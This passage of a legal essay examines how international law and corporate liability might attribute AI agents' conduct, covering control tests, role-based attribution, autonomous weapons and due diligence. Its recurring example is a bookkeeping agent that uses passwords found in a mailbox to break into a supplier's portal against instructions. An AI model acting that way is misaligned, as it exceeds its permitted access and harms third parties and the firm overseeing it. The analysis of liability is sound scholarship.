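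Cassese and the tribunal both overstate how strict effective control is. They say a state must have ordered or enforced the particular crime, but the Court's own formula, as Mačák reads it, requires control only over the operation in which the crime occurred. The difference between effective and overall control is therefore between running an operation and helping to run an organisation. This difference can still be decisive, because a government may pay an army and share its war aims for years without anyone being able to prove that it ran the operation at issue.

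### Where the test stands

Duss (2026), in *Book Symposium ‘Proxy Warfare and International Humanitarian Law’*, reports that most international lawyers follow the Court in rejecting overall control for attribution but accept that it can make a conflict international. Even this accepted use has had little effect during wars. Sponsors and their proxies almost never acknowledge their relationship, and Duss finds no ongoing conflict in which all the parties have applied the *Tadić* approach. International criminal courts, which judge events afterwards, do apply it.

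The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), by contrast, favours a single threshold for classification and attribution, so that no gap opens between the two, according to Duss, who agrees. The ICRC's commentaries on the Geneva Conventions reach military lawyers and policymakers as well as academics. It issued an updated commentary on the Fourth Convention in 2025 after five years of research and consultation, according to its *Protecting civilians in good faith*.

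Duss (2026), in *Book Symposium ‘Proxy Warfare’*, accepts that overall control is not the general rule but argues for a special rule of attribution that applies only in armed conflict. Chatham House, the London policy institute, comes close to this view in its analysis of Russia's cyber proxies, saying that lawyers generally consider overall control sufficient in the context of humanitarian law. The Articles on State Responsibility allow such special rules, but Chen and colleagues note that lawyers dispute whether any exist for cyber operations.

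The European Court of Human Rights has continued to hold states responsible for separatists they support. In 2004 it held Russia responsible for unlawful acts by the separatist authorities in Transdniestria, a region of Moldova, because Russia had given them military and political support. In July 2025, in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands, it held Russia responsible for abuses in eastern Ukraine, including abuses by armed separatists. Overall control would tend to produce the same outcomes, but these rulings are weaker evidence that it is the general rule, because the court often reasons from a state's control over territory.

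Supporters of overall control can make a good case for applying the test to hackers. Cassese argued that terrorists' small cells and secret contacts with officials make it almost impossible to prove that a state instructed each attack, whereas a claimant may be able to show that the state helps to coordinate the campaign. Governments can deal with hackers just as secretly. But the test requires an organised group, and small, loosely connected cells may not qualify. Chatham House finds that most of the cyber proxies it examined are not organised armed groups, because such a group needs a hierarchy that enforces discipline, and volunteers who coordinate only through open online channels have none. This finding concerns who counts as a combatant, but a tribunal applying *Tadić* would face much the same difficulty. It would have to fall back on specific instructions, which are hardest to find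 for these proxies.

### Is an AI agent an organised group?

The tribunal and Cassese were writing about people, so applying their test to AI agents is an analogy. One reason to try it is that automated systems in cyber operations can obscure the human agency that state responsibility has traditionally required, as Chen and colleagues observe. Under overall control, a claimant would not need to find a human decision behind each step.

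A single agent most resembles the tribunal's lone individual. On that reading, the strict standard applies, and the bookkeeping agent's break-in at the supplier's portal is attributable only to the agent, as under the effective control test, because the software firm never instructed it to use other people's passwords and did not approve the login afterwards.

But the reasons for the strict standard apply poorly to software. An agent cannot be sued, so it gains nothing by shifting blame to a company. A hierarchy matters in a militia because it carries the sponsor's influence down to the individual fighter. The bookkeeping firm needs no chain of command, because its standing instructions and permissions affect the agent directly at every step. If a hierarchy is only a way of transmitting control, a court could reasonably drop that requirement for an agent that one firm has configured.

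But a hierarchy also gives a court reason to believe that members usually do what the leadership wants. A firm's instructions do not prove that its agent usually follows them, so the claimant would need evidence that it does, for instance from its records over several months. An agent that often ignored its instructions would look more like the crowd outside the embassy.

Some systems do have a hierarchy. Suppose the firm replaces its bookkeeping agent with a coordinating agent that divides each job among three others, one to read the mail, one to log into portals and one to prepare payments. The coordinator checks their results and can stop any of them. This looks like an organised group if the coordinator's decisions actually bind the others. Separate copies of one model do not form such a group merely because they had the same training, just as graduates of one military academy do not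 form an army. Agents from different companies that meet in an online marketplace do not form an organised group either, even if they copy one another's behaviour.

It would be odd if liability depended on this difference, since the supplier's loss would be the same whether the firm used one agent or, for reasons of cost or speed, divided the work among four. Duss discusses a similar difficulty with private military companies and the Wagner Group, whose tangled structures make it hard to say whether they are organised armed groups. She suggests asking whether the entity fights on behalf of a party to the conflict and whether its members continuously perform the corresponding function. A comparable test for AI would be based on the agent's continuing job for the firm instead of the number of agents and their ranks.

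The tribunal's judgment contains another possible solution. It discusses a state that hires a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat, whom the detective then mistreats. Although the task was lawful, the state is responsible because it specifically requested it. Paying overdue invoices is also lawful, so the break-in could be attributed to whoever requested the payments. But this is a weak basis for liability. The tribunal left the example out of its final formula, and Cassese treats it inconsistently. In one passage he says that the state answers for such a person as it would for an official who exceeds his authority, but in another he requires specific instructions. This reasoning would also place responsibility on the client, who had less influence over the agent's methods than the firm did.

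### Is supplying a model more than support?

In its formula, the tribunal treats training as a form of support. A state that only trains and equips fighters does not have overall control of them. A developer that only trains a model and makes it available seems to be in the same position.

Comparing model training to militia training understates the developer's influence. A militia already has its own habits and loyalties, and a few months of instruction change only some of them. A developer's training produces nearly everything a model can do, and may include rules about what the model should refuse. This is closer to writing an army's doctrine than to teaching its soldiers to shoot. In *Tadić*, the fact that the Bosnian Serb army reflected strategies and tactics devised in Belgrade counted against Yugoslavia.

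Even so, the tribunal relied on much more than shared doctrine, since Belgrade also helped to direct a war with known objectives and operations. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know whether a customer will use it to pay invoices, write poetry or design bridges, so it can hardly be coordinating any of these activities. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download and has no further contact with it resembles an arms supplier. One that runs the model on its own servers gives operational support for every step, but this is still support rather than coordination.

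A developer has overall control of an agent system when it also takes part in the activity the system carries out. If its engineers design the bookkeeping workflow with the firm, decide which portals the agent should visit and adjust its behaviour week by week, the developer is helping to run the bookkeeping. It can have overall control of that system without having any over the thousands of other products that use its model.

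The bookkeeping firm meets this condition much more easily. It equipped the agent with access to the mailbox and the power to make payments, and it organised the work by deciding how the agent should proceed and which suppliers it must not pay. If a court drops the requirement of a hierarchy, the break-in becomes the firm's act, even though the firm never ordered it and did not control that job. Overall control and effective control therefore lead to opposite results here. The client who typed one sentence probably had too small a part in organising the agent's activity to meet the condition, but a large company that sets up its own procedures and assigns the same agent hundreds of jobs a day may well share in running it.

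The tribunal's treatment of evidence would also apply to AI agents. A lack of specific orders is weak evidence against control when the firm has already set the agent's goals, just as Belgrade did not need to give orders when the two armies had the same aims. And a court that looked past Belgrade's withdrawal on paper should give little weight to terms of service declaring that the customer alone controls the agent.

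The Court's objection that overall control reaches too far also applies, to some extent, to companies. A firm would answer for wrongs it could not have prevented through reasonable testing. The test could also discourage supervision. A firm that reviews its agent's plans every morning takes a larger part in running it than a competitor that sells an agent without monitoring it afterwards, so conduct might be attributed to the careful firm but not to the careless one. A court could avoid most of this problem by counting the initial set-up as organisation. A firm that chose the tools, permissions and order of work has organised the agent's activity, whether or not it monitors the agent afterwards.

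## Role-based attribution: answering for whatever an agent does in its assigned function

Both control tests apply to people who are not part of the state. Arming a foreign militia does not make its fighters part of the government's own army, so a court also looks for government control over either the particular operation or the running of the group. It does not need to find such control when a soldier shoots a prisoner. The army armed him and assigned him a role, and the state is responsible for what he does in that role, even if his orders forbade the shooting.

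Some writers think that an AI agent is more like this soldier than like a contra. The agent has no political cause or commanders of its own, and it works only because somebody configured it, gave it tools and put it into service. On this view, a court should ask what function the agent had and whether it caused the harm while performing that function.

### Organs, empowered bodies and disobedience

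Article 4 covers every organ of the state, whether it makes laws, judges cases, fights wars or does anything else. Its rank does not matter, so a village constable's arrest is as much an act of the state as a minister's decree. National law usually shows which bodies are organs, but a state cannot avoid responsibility by failing to classify a body as one. For example, some countries give their police a special status outside the executive, but those police are still organs under international law.

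Article 5 adds bodies outside the state apparatus that have some governmental authority under national law, such as a private company that runs a prison. Only the governmental part of their work is attributed to the state. If a railway company with police powers arrests a passenger, the arrest is an act of the state, but overcharging her for a ticket is not.

Under Article 7, the conduct of an organ or an empowered body remains the state's "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions", provided that it acts in that capacity. In 1914, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman in Mexico City, and shot him when he did not pay. Although nobody had ordered this and it did not benefit the Mexican army, a French-Mexican claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the men had acted as officers and used the means that their rank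 gave them. If a soldier stabs a relative in a private quarrel, the stabbing is not attributed to the state, because he is not acting as a soldier.

The law of war may remove even that limit. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta 2024) explains that some commentators read this as covering soldiers' private acts too, since in wartime it is often unclear whether a soldier is acting in an official or a private capacity.

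Role-based attribution gives a claimant a large advantage over the control tests. The claimant has to prove only the wrongdoer's position and function, and the state cannot defend itself by showing that it had forbidden the act. Article 7 does not cover outsiders who act under a state's instructions, direction or control (Article 8), so much depends on whether an AI agent counts as part of the state.

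### Complete dependence

A state could settle attribution by naming its AI agents as organs in its own law. Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) cites, but disagrees with, the legal scholar Jaemin Lee's argument that Article 4 leaves room for this. But a government that wants to be able to deny its agents' conduct will not pass such a law. International law addresses the same problem with human groups by allowing a court to treat a group that depends completely on a state as an organ of that state, whatever the state's own law provides.

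The International Court of Justice introduced the idea in its 1986 judgment on the contras, before it turned to effective control. It asked whether the contras depended on the United States so heavily, and the United States controlled them so closely, that they were in effect one of its organs. Evidence that the United States had created the contra force would have suggested dependence, but the Court was not satisfied that it had. The Court also considered the contras' reliance on American support and the choice of their leaders, but found no clear evidence that the United States had used its potential for control in all areas of their activity.

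In 2007 the Court applied the test to the Bosnian Serbs and specified that the group must be merely the state's instrument, with no real autonomy. The Bosnian Serb army could not have carried out its most important operations without Yugoslav support, but its leaders had disagreed with Belgrade about strategy, which the Court took as evidence of limited but real independence. The Court added that a finding of complete dependence should be exceptional.

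A claimant who proves complete dependence need not prove control over each operation, because the group's conduct is attributed to the sponsor as its own army's would be. But human groups almost never meet the test. Their members have grievances and loyalties that predate the sponsor, and their leaders can refuse an order even if they would lose their supplies.

*Treaty-Following AI* argues that software easily meets the test, because an agent cannot run without the computing power that the deploying state supplies. According to the article, that dependence would probably be enough even if a private company had trained the underlying model. It adds that a state exercises a "great degree of control" over a loyal agent just by giving it high-level goals.

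The argument about dependence is convincing, at least where the agent runs on the state's own machines. The argument about control is weaker because it assumes a loyal agent, and disputes will mostly concern agents that did something their principals did not want. Still, courts judge complete dependence by the whole relationship. The Bosnian Serb leaders' disagreements counted against complete dependence because the leaders pursued a policy of their own. An agent that tries a stray password to finish its task has gone against its principal's wishes, but it has no policy of its own. If an agent consistently pursued some aim against the state that ran it, the comparison with the Bosnian Serb leadership would be much closer.

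A further difficulty is that many public bodies will rent their agents. Suppose a tax ministry subscribes to an agent that runs on a supplier's servers. The ministry pays for the computing power, but the supplier provides it and can withdraw it. The agent depends on the supplier at least as much as on the ministry, so it is hard to call the agent solely the ministry's instrument.

### Who attacked the villagers?

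Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, describes an army base with an automatic defence system that can fire on people as well as on missiles. The system looks for armed people near the base who ignore warnings or keep off the roads. One evening, a militia attacks a nearby village. The villagers flee across the dark fields towards the base, carrying machetes to protect themselves, and do not respond to the lights and audio warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries for confirmation and authorises fire after they report hostile intent. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without human confirmation or authorisation.

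The first version raises no problem of attribution, because the commander is an organ of the state. The state may still escape responsibility. Pacholska thinks that an army does not breach the rule against attacking civilians if it took every feasible precaution and made an honest and reasonable mistake. Gaeta thinks that such mistakes usually do not affect whether there was a breach. They disagree about the primary rule, and their disagreement would be the same if the sentries had made the mistake without a machine.

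Writers disagree about attribution in the second version. Bérénice Boutin assumes that a state is responsible only if human conduct helped to cause the breach. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, she observes that operators who can abort an automatic system's attack have little time and a poor view of the situation, so their role may be almost meaningless. The same can be true of operators who formally approve a machine's recommendations but cannot check them. She therefore looks to the people who decided to deploy the system and set the limits within which it could fire. Their decisions are acts of the state and contributed to the harm.

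Boutin sees a possible problem only with future systems so independent that their link to any human decision becomes too weak. She suggests applying Article 8 to these systems by treating the AI as an agent that acts under the state's direction or control. She is uneasy about this suggestion because it implies that a machine can be an independent agent with some subjectivity, and she would rather preserve the role of humans. According to Verfassungsblog, she absolves the state in such cases, but she concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states.

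Gaeta rejects the premise about causation. Roberto Ago, who shaped the attribution rules, wrote that attribution has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". A state cannot act physically, so each of its acts is a person's act that a legal rule assigns to it. The rule assigns the act because the person was performing a state function. In the second version of the story, soldiers used a weapon to defend a base, which is plainly such a function. The weapon is their tool, however sophisticated it is, and its failure does not change who carried out the attack.

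Gaeta also finds Boutin's position inconsistent. If deciding to deploy an almost autonomous weapon is a sufficient cause of what the weapon does, deciding to deploy a fully autonomous one should be too. She notes that armies already disclose little about their attacks, and worries that if unexplained machine behaviour fell outside attribution, a state could blame every unlawful strike on software that nobody can interpret.

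Pacholska reaches the same result under present law with a different argument. A commander who cannot foresee that a weapon will engage only lawful targets should not use it, so the wrongful conduct is the decision to field the system. But this makes the state's responsibility depend on the commander's wrongdoing. If the weapon had passed its legal review and the commander used it in conditions just like those of its tests, it seems unfair to try the commander in a military court because the weapon malfunctioned.

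For such cases, Pacholska proposes reading Article 4 as if it referred to "organs or agents" and treating the weapon itself as an agent of the state. The International Law Commission cites seven arbitral awards from 1901, on claims by Italians living in Peru, that held states responsible for violations by their "agents". In 1949, the International Court of Justice broadly defined an agent of the United Nations as any person through whom the organisation acts. Pacholska sees nothing in this definition that rules out a machine. She presents her reading as a proposal for future law and says it would not give machines legal personality or moral standing.

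Her proposal covers only weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, and in 2022 she wrote that none existed. Sari's *Autonomous Lethal Drones* discusses a June 2026 report that Ukrainian forces had used fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers in a single test in 2024. Even those drones may fall outside her proposal, because a drone can find and attack soldiers by itself without being able to change its own rules.

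Samuli Haataja's argument covers autonomous software in general and relies on the existing text. Articles 4 and 5 refer to an "entity" as well as to persons, and Haataja, whom *Treaty-Following AI* quotes, finds it conceptually easy to view autonomous software as an entity. Whether something is an entity in this sense depends on its relationship with the state and the functions it performs, not on legal personality under national law. A state could still choose to give its agents a limited legal status. This would require registration, which could make it easier to trace a wrongful act to a particular agent and then to the state.

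Boutin and Gaeta attribute what people do with a machine, while Haataja would attribute what the machine itself does, as Pacholska also proposes. If Gaeta is right, Pacholska's proposal is unnecessary for weapons, because an army already answers for a malfunction without any need to blame the commander.

### The human act that an act of state requires

One sentence in the International Law Commission's commentary makes it hard to attribute a machine's own conduct to a state, because it requires "some action or omission" by people in every act of the state. Verfassungsblog interprets the whole text accordingly, taking words such as "organ" and "entity" to identify the people behind the conduct. It objects that Pacholska and Haataja show only that nothing forbids their reading, when they need a positive basis for it. The objection has some force, since the Court's definition of an agent, for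 example, begins with "any person" and mentions paid officials and permanent employees.

*Treaty-Following AI* replies that "some" human action is a low bar, but this answers only part of the objection. Nearly every agent meets that condition, but meeting a necessary condition does not make everything else the agent does the state's conduct. The article also cites a 2022 report by a United Nations group of experts on autonomous weapons, which affirmed that every internationally wrongful act of a state entails its responsibility, including acts that involve such weapons. That principle applies only once there is an act of the state, so it cannot show when there is one.

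Gaeta's reply is better because it accepts the requirement of human involvement and meets it. People acting for the state used the system, and in her view it does not matter whether the system's autonomous action caused the breach. The context of the Commission's sentence supports her, because the Commission was explaining that a state can act only through others, not distinguishing the work of officials from that of their equipment.

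Gaeta's account fits weapons better than office software. The soldiers at the base launched an attack that hit the wrong people, so what they did and what went wrong are the same kind of act. If officials at a tax ministry ask an agent to process invoices and it breaks into a foreign server, the intrusion is a different kind of act from anything they set out to do. Gaeta would still attribute it to the state, since she extends her conclusion to any intelligent system that a state's organs deploy. A tribunal that hesitated to say that the officials had broken in could more easily reach the same result through Haataja's argument, which attributes the software's own conduct to the state. But it would then have to read the Commission's sentence loosely.

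Even if everything an AI agent does is an act of the state, there may be no breach if the state's duty presupposes a person who is not there. For example, Gaeta notes that treaties on rescue at sea require a state to make the master of a ship help people in distress. Lawyers now dispute whether such rules apply to an autonomous ship with no master on board.

### A company's agents

These four writers are concerned with states, but the idea carries over fairly naturally to companies. A company, like a state, is a legal person without a body and acts only through others. In the bookkeeping example, role-based attribution makes the break-in the software firm's act, because the firm gave the agent the job of paying invoices and the agent broke into the supplier's portal to pay one, using the mailbox access that came with the job. The supplier would not have to prove that the firm ran this operation,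 and the court would not have to decide whether a single agent can be an organised group. A written instruction to "never use anyone else's password" would not help the firm, just as Mexico could not rely on its officers' lack of permission to extort money.

The developer did not give the agent its bookkeeping job, so the break-in is not the developer's act. The client gave the agent a task, but within a job that the firm had already defined. The client is therefore more like a citizen who asks an official for a service than the state that appointed the official. A company that installs an agent in its own accounts department and decides its purpose has assigned the role itself, and would answer for what the agent does in that role.

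Role-based attribution could reach further for companies than it does for states. Under this rule, a state answers for its soldiers' conduct only when they act in their official capacity, which excludes private matters such as family quarrels. The same requirement would exclude very little of an AI agent's conduct, because an agent has no private life and does nearly everything with the access and computing power that came with its job.

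*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes a proposal of this kind for companies by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis. Diamantis thinks the law is out of date in assuming that companies act only through human beings. He proposes that courts treat whatever an AI system does as a firm's own act if the firm controls the system and profits from its work. The law would in effect treat the AI as an employee, so the existing rules on corporate liability for employees would apply.

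Diamantis's test of control and benefit clearly covers the bookkeeping firm, which configured the agent and charges for its work. It may also cover the developer, which shaped the model's behaviour through training and earns money each time the agent calls the model. The test therefore needs to specify how much control is enough. A test based on the assigned role avoids this problem because it depends on who gave the agent its job.

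Slabe, writing after AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, calls the proposal elegant but objects that it ignores the firm's precautions. A rule of attribution treats the agent's conduct as the company's own, so a firm that tested its agent for months and blocked every suspicious login would be as guilty as one that did nothing. Slabe also doubts that the proposal can establish the guilty mind that most crimes require. An AI has no state of mind, so Diamantis would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which prosecutors may find difficult and expensive to prove.

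The objection about precautions is right about how attribution works. A state cannot escape responsibility for a soldier's crime by proving that it trained him well. Whether this is a defect depends on the consequences of attribution. If the supplier only wants the cost of restoring its records, there is a fair case for making the firm pay however careful it was, because it chose to use the agent and earns money from it, while the supplier had no say. A criminal conviction also condemns the firm, even if a judge reduces the fine, and that is hard to justify when the firm took every reasonable step.

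Slabe instead proposes a new offence modelled on a 2023 British statute that makes it a crime for a large organisation to fail to prevent certain frauds by people acting for it. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed the system. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. It would be liable for its own failure to prevent the harm, and the agent's conduct would not have to fit the definition of any existing crime.

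## Due diligence: answering for one's own failure to prevent harm

Slabe's proposed offence resembles the much older duty of due diligence, under which states answer for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by others. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard near Liverpool built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy. British officials received evidence of the ship's purpose but acted too late to stop it from leaving, and it destroyed dozens of merchant ships from the northern states. In 1872, arbitrators held that Britain had failed to use due diligence as a neutral country, and ordered it to pay $15.5 million for the damage that the *Alabama* and two other ships had done. The arbitrators did not have to treat the shipbuilders or the Confederate crew as agents of Britain.

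### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers, the *Saumarez* and the *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters, in a channel that the Royal Navy had swept and believed to be safe. By Britain's count, the explosions killed 44 people and injured 42. Britain suggested that Albania had laid the mines itself, but offered almost no evidence, and Albania had only a few launches and motor boats. Britain's main theory was that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers a few days before the explosions. The Court found that this fell short of the certainty required for such a grave charge, and it never learned who had laid the mines.

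The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) depends instead on Britain's last argument, that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The Court held that a state's control of its territory and waters does not by itself show that it knew, or ought to have known, of every unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But the same control usually prevents the victim from collecting direct evidence. The Court therefore let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

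Albania had been watching the strait closely. One of its coastal batteries had fired towards two British cruisers in May. Shortly before the explosions, the acting commander of the coastal defences had received an order for the lookout posts to report every movement in the channel. When British minesweepers found the minefield in November, Albania protested about the sweeping but not about the mines, although a foreign power that laid them without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Albania also opened no investigation. The Court thought this behaviour made sense only if Albania knew about the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

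The Court also considered whether Albania's lookouts could have seen the minelaying. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's naval experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area. The experts ran a test on a moonless night with a low, blacked-out motor vessel. Observers at one of the lookout posts heard its engine at 1,800 metres and saw it at 570. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying. The Soviet judge, Krylov, dissented because he would not condemn a state on probabilities.

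Albania was responsible only if it both knew about the mines and had time to act. The Court accepted that if the minelayers had come only the night before, Albania might have been unable to notify all shipping. But a lookout reported the British warships at about one in the afternoon, and the *Saumarez* hit a mine almost two hours later. Albania could have warned the ships in that time but did nothing. By eleven votes to five, the Court held it responsible for the explosions and the deaths. Later in 1949, the Court ordered Albania to pay £843,947.

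### Tehran and Srebrenica

Militants attacked the United States embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979. In *Case Concerning United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980), the International Court of Justice could not establish that the militants were acting for Iran when they broke in. But treaties on diplomatic relations required Iran to protect the embassy, and its authorities knew this, knew that they had to act urgently and had the means to do so. They had taken appropriate steps in several similar incidents around then, but in this case they neither stopped the attack nor made the militants leave.

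In the second phase, Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation and said that most of the hostages would stay under arrest until the United States returned the former Shah and his property. The Court held that this decision turned the militants into agents of Iran and the occupation into Iran's own act. Iran was therefore responsible at first for an omission and later for the hostage-taking itself. If courts applied this reasoning to companies, the bookkeeping firm would be adopting the break-in as its own if it found out how its agent had entered the supplier's portal and told it to keep using the password.

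The Bosnian case extended the duty to killings outside Serbia's territory. The Genocide Convention requires states to prevent genocide as well as to refrain from committing it. In 2007 the Court held that a state breaches the duty to prevent if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power that might have helped prevent genocide. The duty arises as soon as the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, had told the mediator David Owen in 1993 that he feared a bloodbath if Bosnian Serb troops entered Srebrenica. Belgrade's political, military and financial ties with the Bosnian Serbs gave it more influence over them than any other government had. The Court found no sign that Belgrade had used this influence to prevent the massacre.

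Serbia could not defend itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed anyway. The Court reasoned that several states acting together might succeed where each would fail alone, so a state's weak influence does not excuse it from trying.

The Court would, however, have awarded compensation only if it could conclude, with enough certainty, that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had done its duty. The evidence did not show this, so the only remedy Bosnia received for the failure to prevent the genocide was the Court's declaration that Serbia had broken the law.

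### Knowledge, influence and reasonable measures

UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing by the UN's disarmament research institute, draws two preconditions from the Corfu judgment. The state must have known of the potential harm and had a real possibility of preventing or reducing it. A state that meets both conditions breaches its duty if it fails to take reasonable measures.

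Courts have not always required the same degree of knowledge. The Court found that Albania actually knew about the mines, though Britain had to prove this indirectly. In the Bosnian case it was enough that Serbia *should* have known of a serious risk. The Corfu judgment is ambiguous on this point. Ridings (2024), in *La diligencia debida en el derecho internacional*, notes that the English text forbids a state to "knowingly" allow its territory to be used against other states' rights, while the French text omits the adverb. Ridings now leads the International Law Commission's study of due diligence, and her colleague Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, argues that a state can legally be expected to know more as its technical capabilities improve.

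That expectation has limits. For cyber operations, a 2021 report by UN governmental experts says that a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of the wrongdoing or if somebody has notified it in good faith. UNIDIR points out that, under the report, states need not monitor everything that happens on their networks. Notice therefore matters a great deal in practice, because a government that could reasonably have missed one infected server among millions can no longer plead ignorance once another government has sent it the address.

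The second element, capacity, requires much less than the attribution tests do. The United States' power to cut off support for the contras did not amount to effective control, but for due diligence, a claimant needs to prove just such an unused power to prevent harm. Similarly, Serbia's ties to the Bosnian Serb army obliged it to intervene, even though they were too weak to make the massacre Serbia's own act.

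The third element is about conduct, so a state that does everything reasonable is not responsible if the harm happens anyway. The *Alabama* arbitrators said that a government's care must be proportionate to the risk its inaction creates for others, and in later decisions the standard also depends on the danger and the state's means. A state need not break the law to meet the standard. In the Bosnian case, the Court said that each state may act only within the limits of international law.

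### The climate opinion and the Commission's study

In a unanimous advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. It called the standard stringent because the threat is so serious. What a state must do depends on the available science and technology, international rules and standards, and the state's own resources. A state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions, whether or not those emissions are attributable to the state.

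The duty in the climate opinion is to supervise whole industries over many years, whereas Albania's duty in Corfu was to warn particular ships about a particular minefield. Supervision seems closer to what governments would have to do about AI agents. But the Court could draw on climate treaties and on decades of scientific assessments that governments had already accepted. Governments have no comparable body of agreed findings on AI agents. Just Security describes plans for a new UN scientific panel on AI with 40 independent members, which might eventually supply some of these findings.

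Lawyers also disagree about how far the opinion reaches beyond the environment. The notice for a lecture by Ridings on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast raises the question of whether the Court has made it possible to recognise a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states. The alternative is that due diligence remains only a standard for judging whether a state has met some more specific obligation. Under a general duty, a government that ignored a dangerous AI agent on its territory could be responsible even if no treaty mentioned the subject. Otherwise, the injured state would first have to identify a specific obligation that the government had breached.

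The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025, and Ridings presented her first report on it in 2026. The Commission lists the topic as work in progress (International Law Commission, 2026). Ridings and Oyarzábal both think it is too early to decide whether due diligence belongs among the primary rules or, like attribution, among the secondary ones.

### How Coco and Dias apply the duty to AI

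In *‘Handle with Care’* (2024), Antonio Coco and Talita Dias rely on several protective obligations rather than a single general duty. They argue that due diligence is a standard of conduct within these obligations, and that the obligations already apply to the design, development and deployment of AI. The obligations include the Corfu Channel principle, the rule against causing harm across borders, and duties under human rights law and humanitarian law. The Geneva Conventions, for example, require states to respect humanitarian law and to ensure that others respect it. Coco and Dias recommend measures including impact assessments, testing, training, continued oversight and human involvement.

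This approach avoids some of the uncertainty about a general duty. If a government lets a company test an AI agent on hospital patients without safeguards, the patients can invoke the state's duty to protect their health and lives, whatever the Commission decides about due diligence. But each protective obligation has its own scope, so a duty to protect people within a country's borders may not help a foreign company whose records an agent corrupts.

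In her work for the Partnership on AI, Dias extends the argument to privately run agents. She writes in Just Security that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory. On this view, the duty protects governments, companies and individuals abroad, and covers both malfunctions and deliberate misuse. A state could therefore be responsible for supervising a private agent poorly even though the agent's conduct is not attributable to the state.

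The word "arguably" is justified because the Corfu judgment was about a known danger, and a government can permit a new industry without knowing that any particular agent will cause harm. Dias acknowledges that state responsibility usually depends on harm being foreseeable and that agents may be unpredictable. Her argument is much stronger where a government has ignored specific warnings, such as a foreign regulator's report that a locally hosted agent was attacking hospital computers.

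It may also be unclear which government has to act, because the developer, the deployer and the servers may each be in a different country. Oyarzábal doubts that a strictly territorial duty suits such problems. The Bosnian judgment offers an alternative, because it based the duty on a state's influence over the wrongdoers and did not require control of the place where they acted. On that reasoning, all three governments could have duties, though the one that can order the servers offline might have to do more. However, the Court was interpreting the Genocide Convention and did not say that every duty of prevention extends as far.

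### Reasonable steps for each party

Coco and Dias write mainly about states, so a similar duty for a developer, deployer or user would have to come from national law, such as the law of negligence, or from a contract. The three elements can still help decide what such a duty should require, because the parties have different information about an agent and different powers over it.

The *developer* knows the model best but usually knows little about the job. Before release, it can put stray passwords in simulated mailboxes and record how often the model uses one when it reaches a locked portal. If this happens regularly, the developer can train the model to stop and ask, and tell deployers how often it still uses the passwords. After release, the developer should have a way to receive reports of harm, try to reproduce them and warn other customers whose agents may do the same thing. A developer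 that runs the model on its own servers can suspend a customer who ignores such a warning. It loses that power if it publishes the model for download, so it has to take more care beforehand.

The *deployer*, the bookkeeping firm, is best placed to prevent the break-in. It knows that business mailboxes contain passwords and that suppliers' portals sometimes lock. It could remove login details from the emails before the agent reads them and give it a separate store of client-approved credentials. It could also block logins to any other account and require a person's approval before the agent first uses a new portal. A trial run against a locked test portal would have cost little and might have revealed the problem. The firm also needs records of what the agent does and an alarm that reaches someone who can stop the agent.

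A *user* who types one sentence should have a lighter duty. The client did not design the agent and may have no way of testing it. But the client knows its own suppliers, and it can withhold access to mailboxes the agent does not need, tell the agent that the Friday deadline does not apply to disputed invoices, and look at the agent's report before starting another job. A bank that runs thousands of tasks a day through the same agent can do more, including running its own tests, and a court should expect more of it.

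A warning can raise the standard of diligence expected of a developer, deployer or user. Suppose the supplier emails the firm on Wednesday to say that someone is trying old passwords on its portal from the firm's address. The firm may not have foreseen the problem when it built the agent, but it has now been told and can switch the agent off. If the agent breaks in on Thursday because nobody read the email, the firm's position resembles Albania's during the two hours before the explosions. The firm should also warn its other clients' suppliers if they face the same danger. A developer that receives the email instead may be unable to identify the job, but it can pass the warning on.

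Privacy law and confidentiality limit what these parties may do. A developer should not read every customer's correspondence to look for passwords, just as states need not monitor every message that crosses their networks. The developer can run automatic checks on patterns of use and investigate credible complaints, but it will know less than the deployer, which already processes the client's mail to do the work.

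### How uncertain is the standard?

"Reasonable measures" is vague, and international lawyers have had trouble making it more precise. French and Stephens (2014), in *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*, sought to establish whether the standard means the same thing in different fields of law. According to Oyarzábal, the International Law Association later ended the project because it had found no workable method that covered all the fields. Ridings also considers the content of the duty poorly defined.

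Because of this uncertainty, courts may judge companies in hindsight. A developer may have tested whether its model would steal passwords but not whether it would forge invoices, and after a forgery a court could easily conclude that the need for the second test was obvious. Companies that fear such judgments may produce a lot of paperwork without making their agents much safer. A standard that depends on current technology also changes quickly, so tests that were reasonable when a firm launched its agent may look careless a year later.

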